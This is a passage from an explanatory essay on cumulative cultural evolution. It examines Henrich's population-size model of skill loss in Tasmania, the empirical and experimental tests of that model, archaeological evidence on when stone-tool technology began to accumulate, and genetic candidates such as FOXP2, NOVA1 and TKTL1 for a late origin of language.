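| 9 | 4,550 |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. A larger β lowers that number, because people who make more varied mistakes are more likely to find an improvement by accident.

*N* is the number of people who learn from one another, a group that can be much larger than a band or village. For Tasmania, Henrich excludes children and assumes that men and women learn different tasks, which leaves about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a difficulty of 8 would go from gaining 0.87β per generation to losing 0.74β. A skill with a difficulty of 6 would still improve, but less than half as fast. The model can therefore explain why stone tools improved while other techniques disappeared.

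Small population size can also explain why lost techniques did not return. People may have reinvented fishing nets several times, but each reinvention would have deteriorated again before it spread and improved.

### Do people really copy the best expert?

In a 2016 critique, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and their colleagues argued that learners in a real population cannot all find and copy the most skilled person. In their simulations, the link between population size and cultural complexity disappeared if people copied only their parents, random individuals or the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that real learners combine several strategies, and that many later models find an effect of population size without assuming that everyone copies the best person.

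The original paper includes a version in which learners copy the best person with probability *p* and otherwise copy a parent. Skill changes more slowly in this version, but the threshold stays the same. However, the threshold is unchanged only if children copy their parents with no average loss. If copying a parent is as hard as copying an expert, the threshold in the model becomes e^((α/β − 0.577)/*p*). At a difficulty of 6, a population that copies the best person half the time would need roughly 50,000 learners instead of 227. This higher threshold makes it easier to explain why small groups lose skills, but harder to explain how they ever kept complicated ones.

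It therefore matters how often people learn from experts. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but boys also learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Khanty fathers in Siberia pass basic ski designs to their sons, who later experiment or borrow features from other people. Henrich and colleagues interpret such cases as learning in two stages, first from parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. The evidence supports the view that people sometimes copy experts, but not all of it shows that learners chose those experts for their success.

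The anthropologist Adrian Bell tested the model more directly with women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and his estimates of α and β suggested that the technique could deteriorate if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact and had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. But contact changed many other things in Tonga, so the loss is weak evidence for the model.

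Andersson and Read object instead that the equation describes how well people perform a skill, while the evidence from Tasmania is about how complex the tools were. To connect the two, Henrich has to assume that people eventually abandon a skill they perform badly. But a badly made net might also be simpler and therefore easier to copy. The decline could then stop at a cruder version that people keep using. The population would still end up with simpler technology, but not through the process the equation describes.

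Henrich and colleagues respond to a related criticism with the example of a bow. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, not just 10% worse, and nobody has any reason to remember how to make arrows. A small decline and a complete loss are both plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether the tool still works after it loses a part.

### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

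In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools across ten island societies in Oceania, where it is easier to tell which groups had contact with each other. Larger populations had more kinds of tool. Societies with more contact with other islands also tended to have more, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Dwight Read objected that Hawaii was an outlier and relied heavily on fish farming. Without Hawaii, the weak evidence for an effect of contact disappeared. When he added a measure of the danger from ocean currents, contact no longer helped explain the number of tools. The study covers only ten societies, so one island or one extra variable can change the result, and the evidence is suggestive at best.

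Studies of foragers mostly find no effect of population size. Collard, Read and others used the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt's counts of the types and parts of tools that foragers used to get food. They found that neither population size nor density predicted how complex the tools were. Read reported that risk and mobility accounted for more than 95% of the variation. This fit is remarkably close for a small set of societies and needs confirmation on new data.

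Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure, because a band of 50 people may exchange ideas with thousands of others. Many of the groups in these studies were highly connected, and they complain that Collard and his co-authors made no effort to measure these connections. Andersson and Read disagree, since later studies included measures closer to the number of people who interacted and still found no effect. The objection about connections is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any negative result could be due to unrecorded contacts.

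The Inuit are a harder case for the theory. The Angmaksalik of eastern Greenland numbered only about 400, including children, and were isolated enough to remain genetically distinct from Inuit further south, but they made a harpoon with 36 parts. According to Andersson and Read, Henrich now accepts that the complexity of Inuit tools reflects adaptation to their environment. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia, numbered about 5,500 but tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest tools in Oswalt's comparison. Henrich counts the Tiwi as support for the theory because they had little contact with the mainland. Population size alone does not predict how complex a group's tools will be.

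Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied the idea to much earlier populations in 2009. In their simulation of many small groups exchanging migrants, denser populations and more migration each allowed greater skill to accumulate. They estimated the population density at which people in Europe could maintain complex technology, then used genetic data to estimate when other regions reached that density. The dates fitted the archaeological record in some regions, but not in southern, central or northern Asia.

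Genetic estimates of population size are a poor guide to how many people could learn from one another. A population that splits into isolated groups can retain more genetic diversity and so appear larger, even though its members have fewer people to learn from. Powell and his colleagues trusted the estimates only where there was evidence that groups had mixed. This precaution was sensible but left fewer regions in which to test the theory.

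Vaesen and his co-authors counted two studies that supported the theory and six that did not. Henrich and colleagues replied that Vaesen's team had counted similar datasets three times and left out eight relevant studies of languages, cities, archaeology and primates. Many of those who wrote the reply had also done the supporting research, while Collard had led much of the research that found no effect. The two sides disagree partly about which studies count as tests, so adding up the results will not settle the dispute.

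### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed people how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was harder to draw but could earn a higher score. Participants then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see what their group had produced in the previous round. Larger groups were more likely to keep making the net and to keep both designs.

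Andersson and Read point out that larger groups would be more likely to produce a good net even if nobody learned from anyone else. If each person has a 20% chance of drawing a good net, at least one person will succeed in 36% of groups of two, but in 97% of groups of 16. They calculated that this effect alone should have produced a stronger link between group size and performance than Derex found. Groups of 16 also performed worse than groups of eight. Derex and his co-authors replied that larger groups are supposed to benefit from having more chances. Their reply supports the claim that size helps, but not the particular process in Henrich's model.

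In three other experiments, people worked on a task after seeing the results of an earlier "generation" (Caldwell and Millen; Muthukrishna and colleagues; Kempe and Mesoudi).

| Experiment | Task | People in each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and Millen (2010) | Paper aeroplanes | 1 to 3 | No effect of group size |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) | Tasks including knot-tying | 1 or 5 | Groups of 5 did better |
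| Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) | Jigsaw puzzles | 1 or 3 | Groups of 3 did better |

Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the aeroplanes may have been too easy to copy for group size to matter, while Kempe and Mesoudi think the designs were too hard to combine. Either explanation could be right, but researchers proposed both after seeing the result. The positive experiments mostly compare one predecessor with a few, so they are weak evidence on whether 4,000 learners would do better than 800.

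Partial connection can work better than full connection. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size, some in which everyone could learn from everyone else and some in which people had only partial contact. Members of fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was doing best, so these groups lost most of their variety of approaches. Partially connected groups kept several approaches going for longer, then combined them into complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. The best arrangement may therefore be separate groups that meet occasionally, although the advantage would be smaller for a task with only one good approach.

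### Isolation without small numbers

Andersson and Read distinguish a strong claim, that population size is the main cause of cultural complexity, from a weak one, that it is one cause among several. They reject the strong claim but think the weak one may be right. Henrich and colleagues likewise say that nobody expects population to be the only cause. The Angmaksalik harpoon and the forager data are enough to reject the strong claim.

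Small groups can also lose skills by chance. If only three people know how to build a kayak and all three drown, the group loses the skill, even if they could have taught it well. Henrich doubts that accidents explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, because accidents would not mainly affect complex skills and people could have reinvented useful ones. His argument is less convincing for the Polar Inuit. With only 100 to 140 people, they may have had very few experts in any craft, and a kayak is hard to reinvent.

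They recovered because the migrants already knew how to make the missing tools. Population size again mattered little, since adding 16 people to about 100 raises ln *N* by only 0.15, which would hardly change the rate of improvement in Henrich's model. Contact can evidently restore within a few years know-how that a small population has failed to reinvent for generations.

A large population may be less protected against losing know-how when each person knows only one trade. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* presents a model in which dividing knowledge among specialists allows a culture to become more complex but also makes it more vulnerable to loss. The Norse settlers in Greenland numbered several thousand at their peak, far more than the Polar Inuit, but disappeared in the fifteenth century after their contact with other Norse people declined. A possible explanation, based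 on this model, is that they were too few to maintain a specialised society alone, but there are many others.

All these comparisons are between people with similar brains. They suggest that technology can improve or deteriorate when patterns of contact change, even if individual ability stays the same. A burst of new tools in the archaeological record could therefore mean that people had begun to meet more often, rather than become cleverer.

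## When did human technology begin to accumulate?

Stone tools stayed simple for more than two million years and became clearly more complex only after about 600,000 years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Ornaments, shaped bone tools and art mostly appear within the last 150,000 years. Several of these turn up in Africa more than 50,000 years ago, and some turn up among Neanderthals. Many archaeologists used to see them as signs of a revolution about 50,000 years ago. All these dates are uncertain because most materials other than stone rot.

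### Counting the steps in a stone tool

To make a chipped stone tool, a person strikes sharp pieces, called flakes, from a lump of stone, called a core. Archaeologists can reconstruct much of this process from the scars on flakes and cores, even those discarded as waste. Chipped stone is also the only technology with a record that spans the whole 3.3 million years.

Researchers can score a tool's complexity by counting the different steps in making it. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) uses a list of 33 steps, such as turning the core, heating the stone so that it flakes more easily, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. Each step counts once, however often the maker repeats it.

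A toolmaker working alone could discover a short sequence of steps by chance, so the step count needs a baseline for what is possible without accumulation. Paige took one from chimpanzees. Some crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Others, in the Republic of Congo, take up to six steps to make brush-tipped probes for catching termites by fraying, splitting and trimming a stem. Another baseline came from an experiment in which Moore and Perston struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a core without planning its shape. This produced objects that looked like handaxes and carefully prepared cores in at most five steps.

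In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) applied this method to 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), they also used experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers and put the baseline at one to six steps. The figure for the earliest period comes from ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

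| Period | Steps in a sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 2–4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Mostly within it, sometimes slightly above |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Up to three times its maximum |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, when the number of steps in toolmaking clearly exceeded the baseline. Paige's dissertation, which used 56 sequences, dated the first small excess to about 1.8 million years ago, when toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda used seven steps. He concluded that they either had cumulative culture or lived in a way that strongly favoured its evolution.

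The baseline may also be too high. Paige counted every step observed in the Congolese group, but a single chimpanzee may not use all six on one probe. He also thinks the technique might be a product of limited accumulation. A lower baseline would put the start of human accumulation earlier. But the archaeological counts may also be too high, because one layer of soil can mix the work of unrelated groups and make their methods look like a single long sequence.

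The number of steps is also an imperfect guide to how hard a tool is to make. Thomas Morgan and colleagues found that modern people learned to strike even simple flakes more effectively when someone taught them with gestures or speech. Early toolmakers may therefore have depended on each other long before their techniques became complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* discusses an earlier count of this kind and expresses doubt that any available dataset properly tests whether technology becomes more complex over time.

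### A million years of handaxes

About 1.7 million years ago, people in Africa began to make handaxes, large stone tools flaked on both sides and often teardrop-shaped. Archaeologists call this tradition the Acheulean. It spread to Europe and Asia and lasted more than a million years. *Homo erectus technological behaviors during the Middle Pleistocene Transition* (Cueva-Temprana, Soto and colleagues, 2025) compares a site in Tanzania's Oldupai Gorge with others of similar age, and describes African Acheulean toolkits as uniform, whatever their date, location or environment.

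The tradition must have had many learners at a time, or people must have kept reinventing it. A single line of teachers and learners would have needed implausibly accurate copying to keep it going for a million years, which is about 40,000 generations of 25 years. By the earlier formula for the average life of a skill, copying could have failed only once in 40,000 attempts.

Claudio Tennie, who makes a similar argument about apes, favours reinvention. People who needed a large cutting edge and worked similar stone might keep arriving at similar shapes. The random-flaking experiment supports this for crude handaxes. Reinvention is a less convincing explanation for the finely made handaxes from Boxgrove in England, which are about 500,000 years old. Modern learners probably need more than 100 hours of practice and spoken instruction to make similar ones.

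There is a similar uncertainty about the Oldowan, the simpler tradition that preceded the Acheulean. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the ability to make stone tools. People who passed the skill on without interruption would leave such a record, but so would people who lost it and soon rediscovered it. Rediscovery might have been easy, since macaques sometimes break off sharp flakes by accident when they miss the nut they are trying to crack (*What Stone-Wielding Macaques Can Tell Us about Early Human Tool Use*, Scientific American).

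Both explanations imply that Acheulean stone technology accumulated little, at least for most of its history. But Paige warns that archaeologists have never agreed on the boundaries of such traditions, so a single label can hide a lot of variety.

Clearer signs of accumulation appear towards the end of the Acheulian. At Jaljulia in Israel, people struck large flakes from handaxes, using a finished tool as a core. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets this as one idea developing out of another. By about 400,000 years ago, toolmakers were using the Levallois method, shaping a core so that the next blow would remove a flake of a planned form. People had also begun hafting, or fixing stone to a handle, which combines parts prepared separately. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that hafting is extremely hard to learn just by watching,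 especially when it requires glue.

### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

Archaeologists have used "behavioural modernity" to mean a set of traits, such as ornaments, pigments and complex tools, that they took as evidence of minds like ours. In the "human revolution" model, these traits appeared suddenly and almost simultaneously across Africa, Europe and Asia between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. The model's supporters inferred a late change in the brain, like the one Klein proposed.

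The best argument for a late date rests on how regularly the evidence occurs. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare claim that only sites less than 40,000 years old routinely suggest the ingenuity and social life of recent hunter-gatherers. Under their standard, older art would count only if archaeologists found many highly patterned objects in deep, sealed layers. This guards against stray objects and accidental scratches, but it would also exclude genuine art that was rare.

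McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, replied that much of the supposed package appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. Their examples include blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance exchange, found at sites far apart in place and time. They concluded that people assembled the package gradually in Africa and later took it elsewhere. Supporters of the revolution also thought modern behaviour began in Africa, so the two sides disagree about how quickly it developed.

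A more recent dataset makes it possible to check the pace. Colagè and d'Errico dated the point at which each of 103 cultural traits became established in the archaeological record. Grouping their dates gives these totals:

| Period | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million–600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.7 |
| 600,000–100,000 years ago | 33 | 7 |
| 100,000–50,000 years ago | 25 | 50 |
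| Last 50,000 years | 27 | 54 |

New traits appeared at about the same rate before and after the supposed revolution, but the dates cluster within those periods. Nineteen traits, seven of them kinds of art, appeared between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, so something did change at about the time proposed for the revolution. But 20 had already appeared between 80,000 and 64,000 years ago, including bows and arrows, bone awls and pierced beads. The totals are only a rough guide, because they depend on which traits the researchers chose and how finely they divided them, with art alone accounting for 11 entries.

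Like McBrearty and Brooks, Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject a single modern package, but they also reject a steady build-up across the whole of Africa. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, and some lasted much longer than others. In their view, people had the necessary abilities long before they regularly used them in ways archaeologists can see.

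New kinds of tool did not always bring immediate practical benefits. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, report that toolmakers in southern Jordan began to get more cutting edge from the same amount of stone only some time after the new tools appeared. A sudden leap in ability should have produced a quicker improvement, although people may have valued the tools for other reasons.

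### What Neanderthals made

If accumulation depended on something unique to *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthal technology should be simpler than that of modern humans. Paige compared six toolmaking sequences from Neanderthals and the closely related *Homo heidelbergensis* with 11 from modern humans who lived more than 12,000 years ago. The sequences from the first group had 9 to 13 steps (median 10.5), and those from modern humans had 7 to 15 (median 10). These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they show no sign of a large one.

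Paige also counted how many kinds of tool and core each site contained. The median was 6.5 kinds at 18 sites of Neanderthals and their relatives, and 8 at 104 modern human sites. He calls this difference insignificant, although the *p*-value he reports, 0.02, would usually count as significant. Modern humans may therefore have had somewhat more varied toolkits. But their sites were in Africa as well as Eurasia, so a wider range of environments could also explain the difference.

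João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico argue that Neanderthals also behaved in ways once thought unique to modern humans. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* lists their evidence: mineral pigments, pierced beads, burials and regional artefact styles. Neanderthals may have learned some of these practices from modern humans where the finds date from when the two could have met, but learning them would still have required abilities similar to those of modern humans.

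The disappearance of Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago is weak evidence that they were less capable than modern humans. Simulations by Michael Barton and colleagues suggest that they could have died out without any disadvantage in cognition, language or social life. If both species had a capacity for cumulative culture, they most likely inherited it from their common ancestor, which would fit technology beginning to accumulate around 600,000 years ago.

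### Modern skeletons and later acceleration

Fossils and DNA suggest that people who looked like us had evolved by about 300,000 years ago, but complex artefacts became common only much later. Longrich's *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* suggests that brains became modern first and culture took longer. The archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself, reached a similar view after examining 195,000-year-old stone tools from Ethiopia. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* reports that he saw nothing primitive about them.

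We should expect some delay if people create new techniques by combining old ones. Five techniques can form 10 different pairs, 10 can form 45, and 20 can form 190. Most pairs are useless, but if a constant share of them works, opportunities grow much faster than the stock of techniques. Progress would look almost flat for a long time and then accelerate, even if brains stayed the same. Population growth and mixing could add to the effect. But a late change in the brain could produce a similar curve, so we cannot tell from its shape which explanation is right.

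Technology accumulated even faster after farming began, about 12,000 years ago. This acceleration is harder to attribute to a change in the brain, because people took up farming independently in several parts of the world, long after their ancestors had separated. Surplus food also allowed some people to specialise. In early farming villages of the eastern Mediterranean, toolmakers struck long blades from both ends of a stone core, a technique so difficult that archaeologists suspect they were specialists. In Hawaii, a privileged class of craftsmen made stone adzes.

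Stone tools, however, show little of this acceleration. The median sequence in Paige's dissertation rose only from 10 steps before 12,000 years ago to 11.5 afterwards. The longest, with 19 steps, came from Sujula in northern Finland, where foragers made blades about 10,000 years ago, well before farming arrived. Much of the later innovation was in pottery, metal, buildings and writing. Stone tools can evidently stay much the same while other technology changes rapidly, so the uniformity of Acheulean handaxes does not prove that other technology did not change.

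### The missing evidence

Older sites have had longer to erode, and archaeologists have found far fewer of them. Paige's dissertation includes 12 toolmaking sequences more than about 770,000 years old and 44 younger ones. With so few early sites, a complex technique that lasted only a short time could easily go unnoticed.

Paige tested how much this matters. His original data gave a 90% probability that accumulation accelerated between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. He then simulated thousands of datasets that allowed for errors in dating and counting, and kept only about three of the 44 younger sequences, so that recent sites were no more densely represented than old ones. The 90% range now ran from 3.39 million years ago almost to the present. Dates within the last million years were still the best supported, but the exact timing of the change is very uncertain.

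Colagè and d'Errico found less cause for concern. They scored how well each of their 103 traits survives and how easily archaeologists can detect it. These scores had no significant relationship with the traits' dates and explained only about 3% of the variation in them. But the test covers only traits that archaeologists have found, so it cannot reveal a practice that left no trace, or how long a perishable object was in use before the oldest surviving example.

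Much early technology may be missing from the archaeological record because wood usually rots. The oldest known wooden spears come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe, where there was too little oxygen for them to rot, and people in Africa may have made similar spears much earlier. In 2023 archaeologists reported a wooden structure about 476,000 years old from a waterlogged site in Zambia. Without that site, there would be little reason to think anybody was building with shaped logs so early.

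The absence of art is just as hard to interpret. The archaeologist Steven Mithen thought it unlikely that people would express symbolic ideas in tattoos, ice or sand without ever using bone or stone. Stibbard-Hawkes tested this reasoning against the belongings of recent African foragers. These people have minds like ours, but they move often and use many perishable materials, so they may leave little durable evidence of symbolic behaviour. We can therefore infer almost nothing about people's minds from the lack of art at a single campsite. A lack of art across a whole continent for 100,000 years would be more informative, but even that could reflect custom rather than ability.

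Poor preservation probably does not fully explain why older symbolic objects are rare. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, which concluded that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real. People were making durable symbols more often, though they may have been able to make them earlier.

### What each timetable would favour

Human technology is unlikely to have started accumulating as late as 50,000 years ago, given the earlier African finds and the long toolmaking sequences of Neanderthals. An abrupt start at that time would be evidence for a late genetic change, especially if the new traits appeared together and then persisted wherever people went. But it might also have happened because populations crossed some threshold of size or contact.

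A slow build-up of technology would support an explanation based on feedback between culture and biology, in which slightly better tools gave slightly better learners an advantage over hundreds of thousands of years. Stone tools from before about 100,000 years ago fit a slow build-up best, although there are so few early sites that a series of small jumps could look like a gradual rise.

Changes in how many people were in contact would explain repeated gains and losses of technology better than changes in the brain, which is unlikely to have improved and deteriorated each time. In the patchy African record, basic flaking seems never to have disappeared for long, while more elaborate techniques came and went. We would expect this pattern if small groups lose difficult skills first. But an apparent loss may be only a gap between the sites archaeologists have found.

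The evidence fits a mixture of the last two timetables, with a long, slow increase followed by uneven bursts. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have come too late to start the accumulation of technology, but could still have sped it up.

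## Did a late genetic change for language start the surge?

No known genetic change fits the idea that language arose suddenly about 50,000 years ago and set off the surge in human technology. The best-known candidate was a version of the gene *FOXP2*, but Neanderthals had it too. A large study in 2018 also found no sign that it had spread recently. A single, older mutation for grammar remains possible, but nobody has identified one, and several smaller changes would explain the evidence at least as well.

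### Two versions of the idea

Klein himself listed two kinds of evidence that fit poorly with his idea of a late change in the brain: signs that some Neanderthals were capable of fully modern behaviour, and signs that some Africans behaved in modern ways more than 90,000 years ago.

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and Chomsky propose that a single mutation gave one person Merge, which joins two linguistic units into a set and can then work on its own results. Bolhuis and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Guess what boys eat". Its last three words take three steps:

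1. Merge joins *eat* and *what*, giving {eat, what}.
2. It joins *boys* to the result, giving {boys, {eat, what}}.
3. It joins that set to *what*, a word already inside it, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}.

English speakers pronounce only the first *what* but understand it as the thing eaten. Every language that linguists have examined carefully has words that appear away from where listeners interpret them, and Merge produces this pattern without an extra rule. Birdsong can be complex too, but Bolhuis and colleagues know of no evidence that it has this nested structure.

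Berwick and Chomsky attribute Merge to a single mutation. They think that Merge has no halfway stage and that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. In their view, Merge first helped people think and only later helped them communicate.

| | Klein | Berwick and Chomsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of the change** | 50,000–40,000 years ago | After *Homo sapiens* appeared but before the main migration out of Africa |
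| **Archaeological record** | Abrupt change about 50,000 years ago | Symbolic objects only after the mutation, from about 100,000 years ago |
| **Who has it** | Everyone alive today, but not Neanderthals or earlier Africans | Everyone alive today, but not Neanderthals |
| **Genome** | Signs that a gene spread rapidly and recently | One change, with a very large advantage, that all living people share |

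The archaeological record counts against Klein's date, because many of the relevant tools and ornaments are older than 50,000 years. Berwick and Chomsky's wider range of dates fits that record better but is harder to test.

### The story of *FOXP2*

*FOXP2*, a gene that controls the activity of other genes, became famous because of a British family known as KE. About half of the family's members over three generations had severe difficulty with speech, and in 2001 geneticists traced this to a mutation in the gene. One faulty copy is enough to cause the disorder.

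The normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee version at only two amino acids, the units that make up proteins. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that these two changes seemed to have spread through a selective sweep within the past 200,000 years.

A selective sweep begins when a helpful mutation appears on one copy of a chromosome. People who inherit it have more surviving children, so it becomes more common, and the DNA on either side of it spreads too. By the end, almost everyone has the same version of that stretch. Geneticists can recognise a recent sweep because the stretch has unusually little variation, and most of its variants are new and rare. The traces fade as further mutations accumulate and chromosomes exchange pieces.

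The 2002 result was never strong evidence for Klein's date of 50,000 years ago, because a sweep within the past 200,000 years could have happened long before then. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* still presented the result as support for Klein, who had told the magazine that finding and dating the genes behind language would help his case.

In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both changes in Neanderthal DNA. The ancestors of Neanderthals had separated from ours several hundred thousand years earlier, so the changes could not have arisen recently in *Homo sapiens* alone. Krause's team suggested that the sweep had begun before the two lines separated. Other geneticists objected that the genetic pattern in living people looked too recent for such an old sweep.

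The sweep itself then came into doubt. The 2002 study had used only 20 people and a small part of the gene. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on the whole gene in 53 people from around the world and in a second, larger dataset. They used a statistic called *D*, which becomes strongly negative when a stretch of DNA has many rare variants. Because population growth also produces rare variants, they compared *FOXP2* with stretches of similar size across the genome.

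About three quarters of the 53 people were not African, roughly as in the original sample. In the whole group, *FOXP2* had a *D* of −1.31, which was in the lowest 5% of the genome and looked like a sweep. But when Atkinson and colleagues analyzed Africans and non-Africans separately, *D* was −0.57 for Africans and −0.66 for everyone else, and neither value was unusual. African populations have more genetic variation, so including a few Africans in a mostly Eurasian sample adds many variants that appear rare.

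The small region Enard's team had studied still had an unusually low *D* among non-Africans in the second dataset, but *D* varied so much between neighbouring stretches of the gene that one low value is weak evidence. A test for a sweep more than 200,000 years ago was inconclusive.

*FOXP2* still matters for speech, as Atkinson's team stresses in *Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language* (TheScienceBreaker). But a gene can be necessary for an ability without having caused it to evolve. Ordinary variation in the gene also seems to matter little. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between 13 common variants and language ability in 812 people.

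One part of *FOXP2* does differ between Neanderthals and most living people. In 2013 Tomislav Maricic and colleagues identified a variant there that may affect how active the gene is, and suggested that it was the real target of the sweep. But Atkinson and colleagues found that 43% of the copies in the ‡Khomani San of South Africa were the older version. If people inherit the two versions at random, nearly one in five ‡Khomani San have only the older one. They speak as fluently as anyone else, so the newer version cannot be essential for language.

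The failure of the *FOXP2* story damages Klein's hypothesis more than Berwick and Chomsky's. *Language*, a reply to the linguist Philip Lieberman by proponents of Merge, points out that *FOXP2* affects the control of movement, including speech, and that speech is different from grammar. This is a fair defence, but it leaves Berwick and Chomsky's hypothesis without a candidate gene.

### *NOVA1* and *TKTL1*

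*NOVA1* is a better candidate than *FOXP2* in one respect, because Neanderthals lacked the modern version. The gene affects how brain cells process the instructions copied from other genes. In almost everyone alive, its protein differs by one amino acid from the one in Neanderthals and most other mammals. Only six of 650,058 human sequences in a large database had the older form.

Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, gave mice the human version of NOVA1. The mice grew normally and did as well as other mice on tests of movement and spatial memory. Pups separated from their mothers made a larger share of their calls at a high pitch. Adult males courting females called about as often as usual, but some of their high-pitched calls were more complex. Mothers showed no preference for the altered pups' calls.

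Mouse calls are largely innate, whereas children have to learn the words and rules of their language. The experiment therefore shows that the change can affect vocal behaviour but gives no evidence about grammar. Experiments on lab-grown human brain tissue have given conflicting results on whether the change has any visible effect.

The evidence that natural selection favoured the modern version of *NOVA1* is suggestive but weak. One test for an ancient sweep gave a *p*-value of 0.046, which Tajima and colleagues treat cautiously because they had tried several tests. Another estimated an advantage of about 0.08% (*p* = 0.019), larger than for most of the other changes they examined but far smaller than Berwick and Chomsky's hypothesis requires. Tajima and colleagues also think the modern version spread before the earliest major split between living populations. They date that split to roughly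 200,000 years ago, which makes the spread much too early for Klein's hypothesis.

*TKTL1* became a candidate because it seemed to affect the number of neurons in the brain. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022) that the modern human version increased the number of certain neuron-producing cells, while the Neanderthal version did not. They worked with developing mouse and ferret brains, fetal human tissue and lab-grown brain tissue. Wieland Huttner, who supervised the study, said in MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals* that it was "tempting to speculate" about an effect on cognition.

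Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal version of TKTL1. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, replied that geneticists already knew this and that the few carriers had no obvious abnormalities.

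In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) looked for such people among about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health study. They found 62 carriers of the older version of *TKTL1*. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the size and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly in the middle of the normal range. Five people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and other modern genes may compensate for the older version.

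Male carriers are the most informative because *TKTL1* is on the X chromosome. Men have only one copy of that chromosome, so a man who carries the older version has no modern version. Molz and colleagues compared the education of nine such men with that of similar men without the older version, and four of the nine had a college or university degree. So the modern version of *TKTL1* is not necessary for language.

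This kind of test works less well for most other genes. Molz and colleagues also searched 37 places in the genome where an earlier catalogue had found the same modern version in everyone. At 17 of them, they found older versions, carried by a total of 103 volunteers, but all except one of these volunteers also had a modern copy. In Berwick and Chomsky's scenario, one modern copy has to be enough for Merge, because the first person with the mutation had only one. A person with one copy of each version would therefore speak normally even if the modern version were the mutation that produced Merge.

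### One large mutation or several smaller ones?

Berwick and Chomsky argue that there was time for only one mutation to spread. Bart de Boer and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) by separating the chance that a mutation of a given size occurs from the chance that it then spreads to everyone.

Let *s* be a mutation's advantage, so that carriers have 1 + *s* times as many surviving children as other people. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even helpful ones, because the first carrier may have no children or may not pass the mutation on. If *s* is not tiny, the chance that a mutation in one person eventually spreads to the whole population is approximately

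1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*))

To estimate how often large advantages occur, de Boer and colleagues used a theoretical result that helpful mutations become exponentially rarer as their advantage increases. They set the average advantage at 1/30, or about 3%, so the share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). The table applies both formulas.

| Advantage (*s*) | Helpful mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading to everyone |
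|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 1 in 400 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 in 3 million | 33% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled the number of surviving children would be very likely to spread, but it would almost never occur. Smaller mutations usually disappear, but there are many more of them, similar ones can occur again, and several can spread at once. De Boer and colleagues simulated a population of 1,500 until its total advantage reached 100%. It practically never got there through a single mutation. It usually took a moderate number, and in nearly every run at least one had an advantage of between 10% and 40%.

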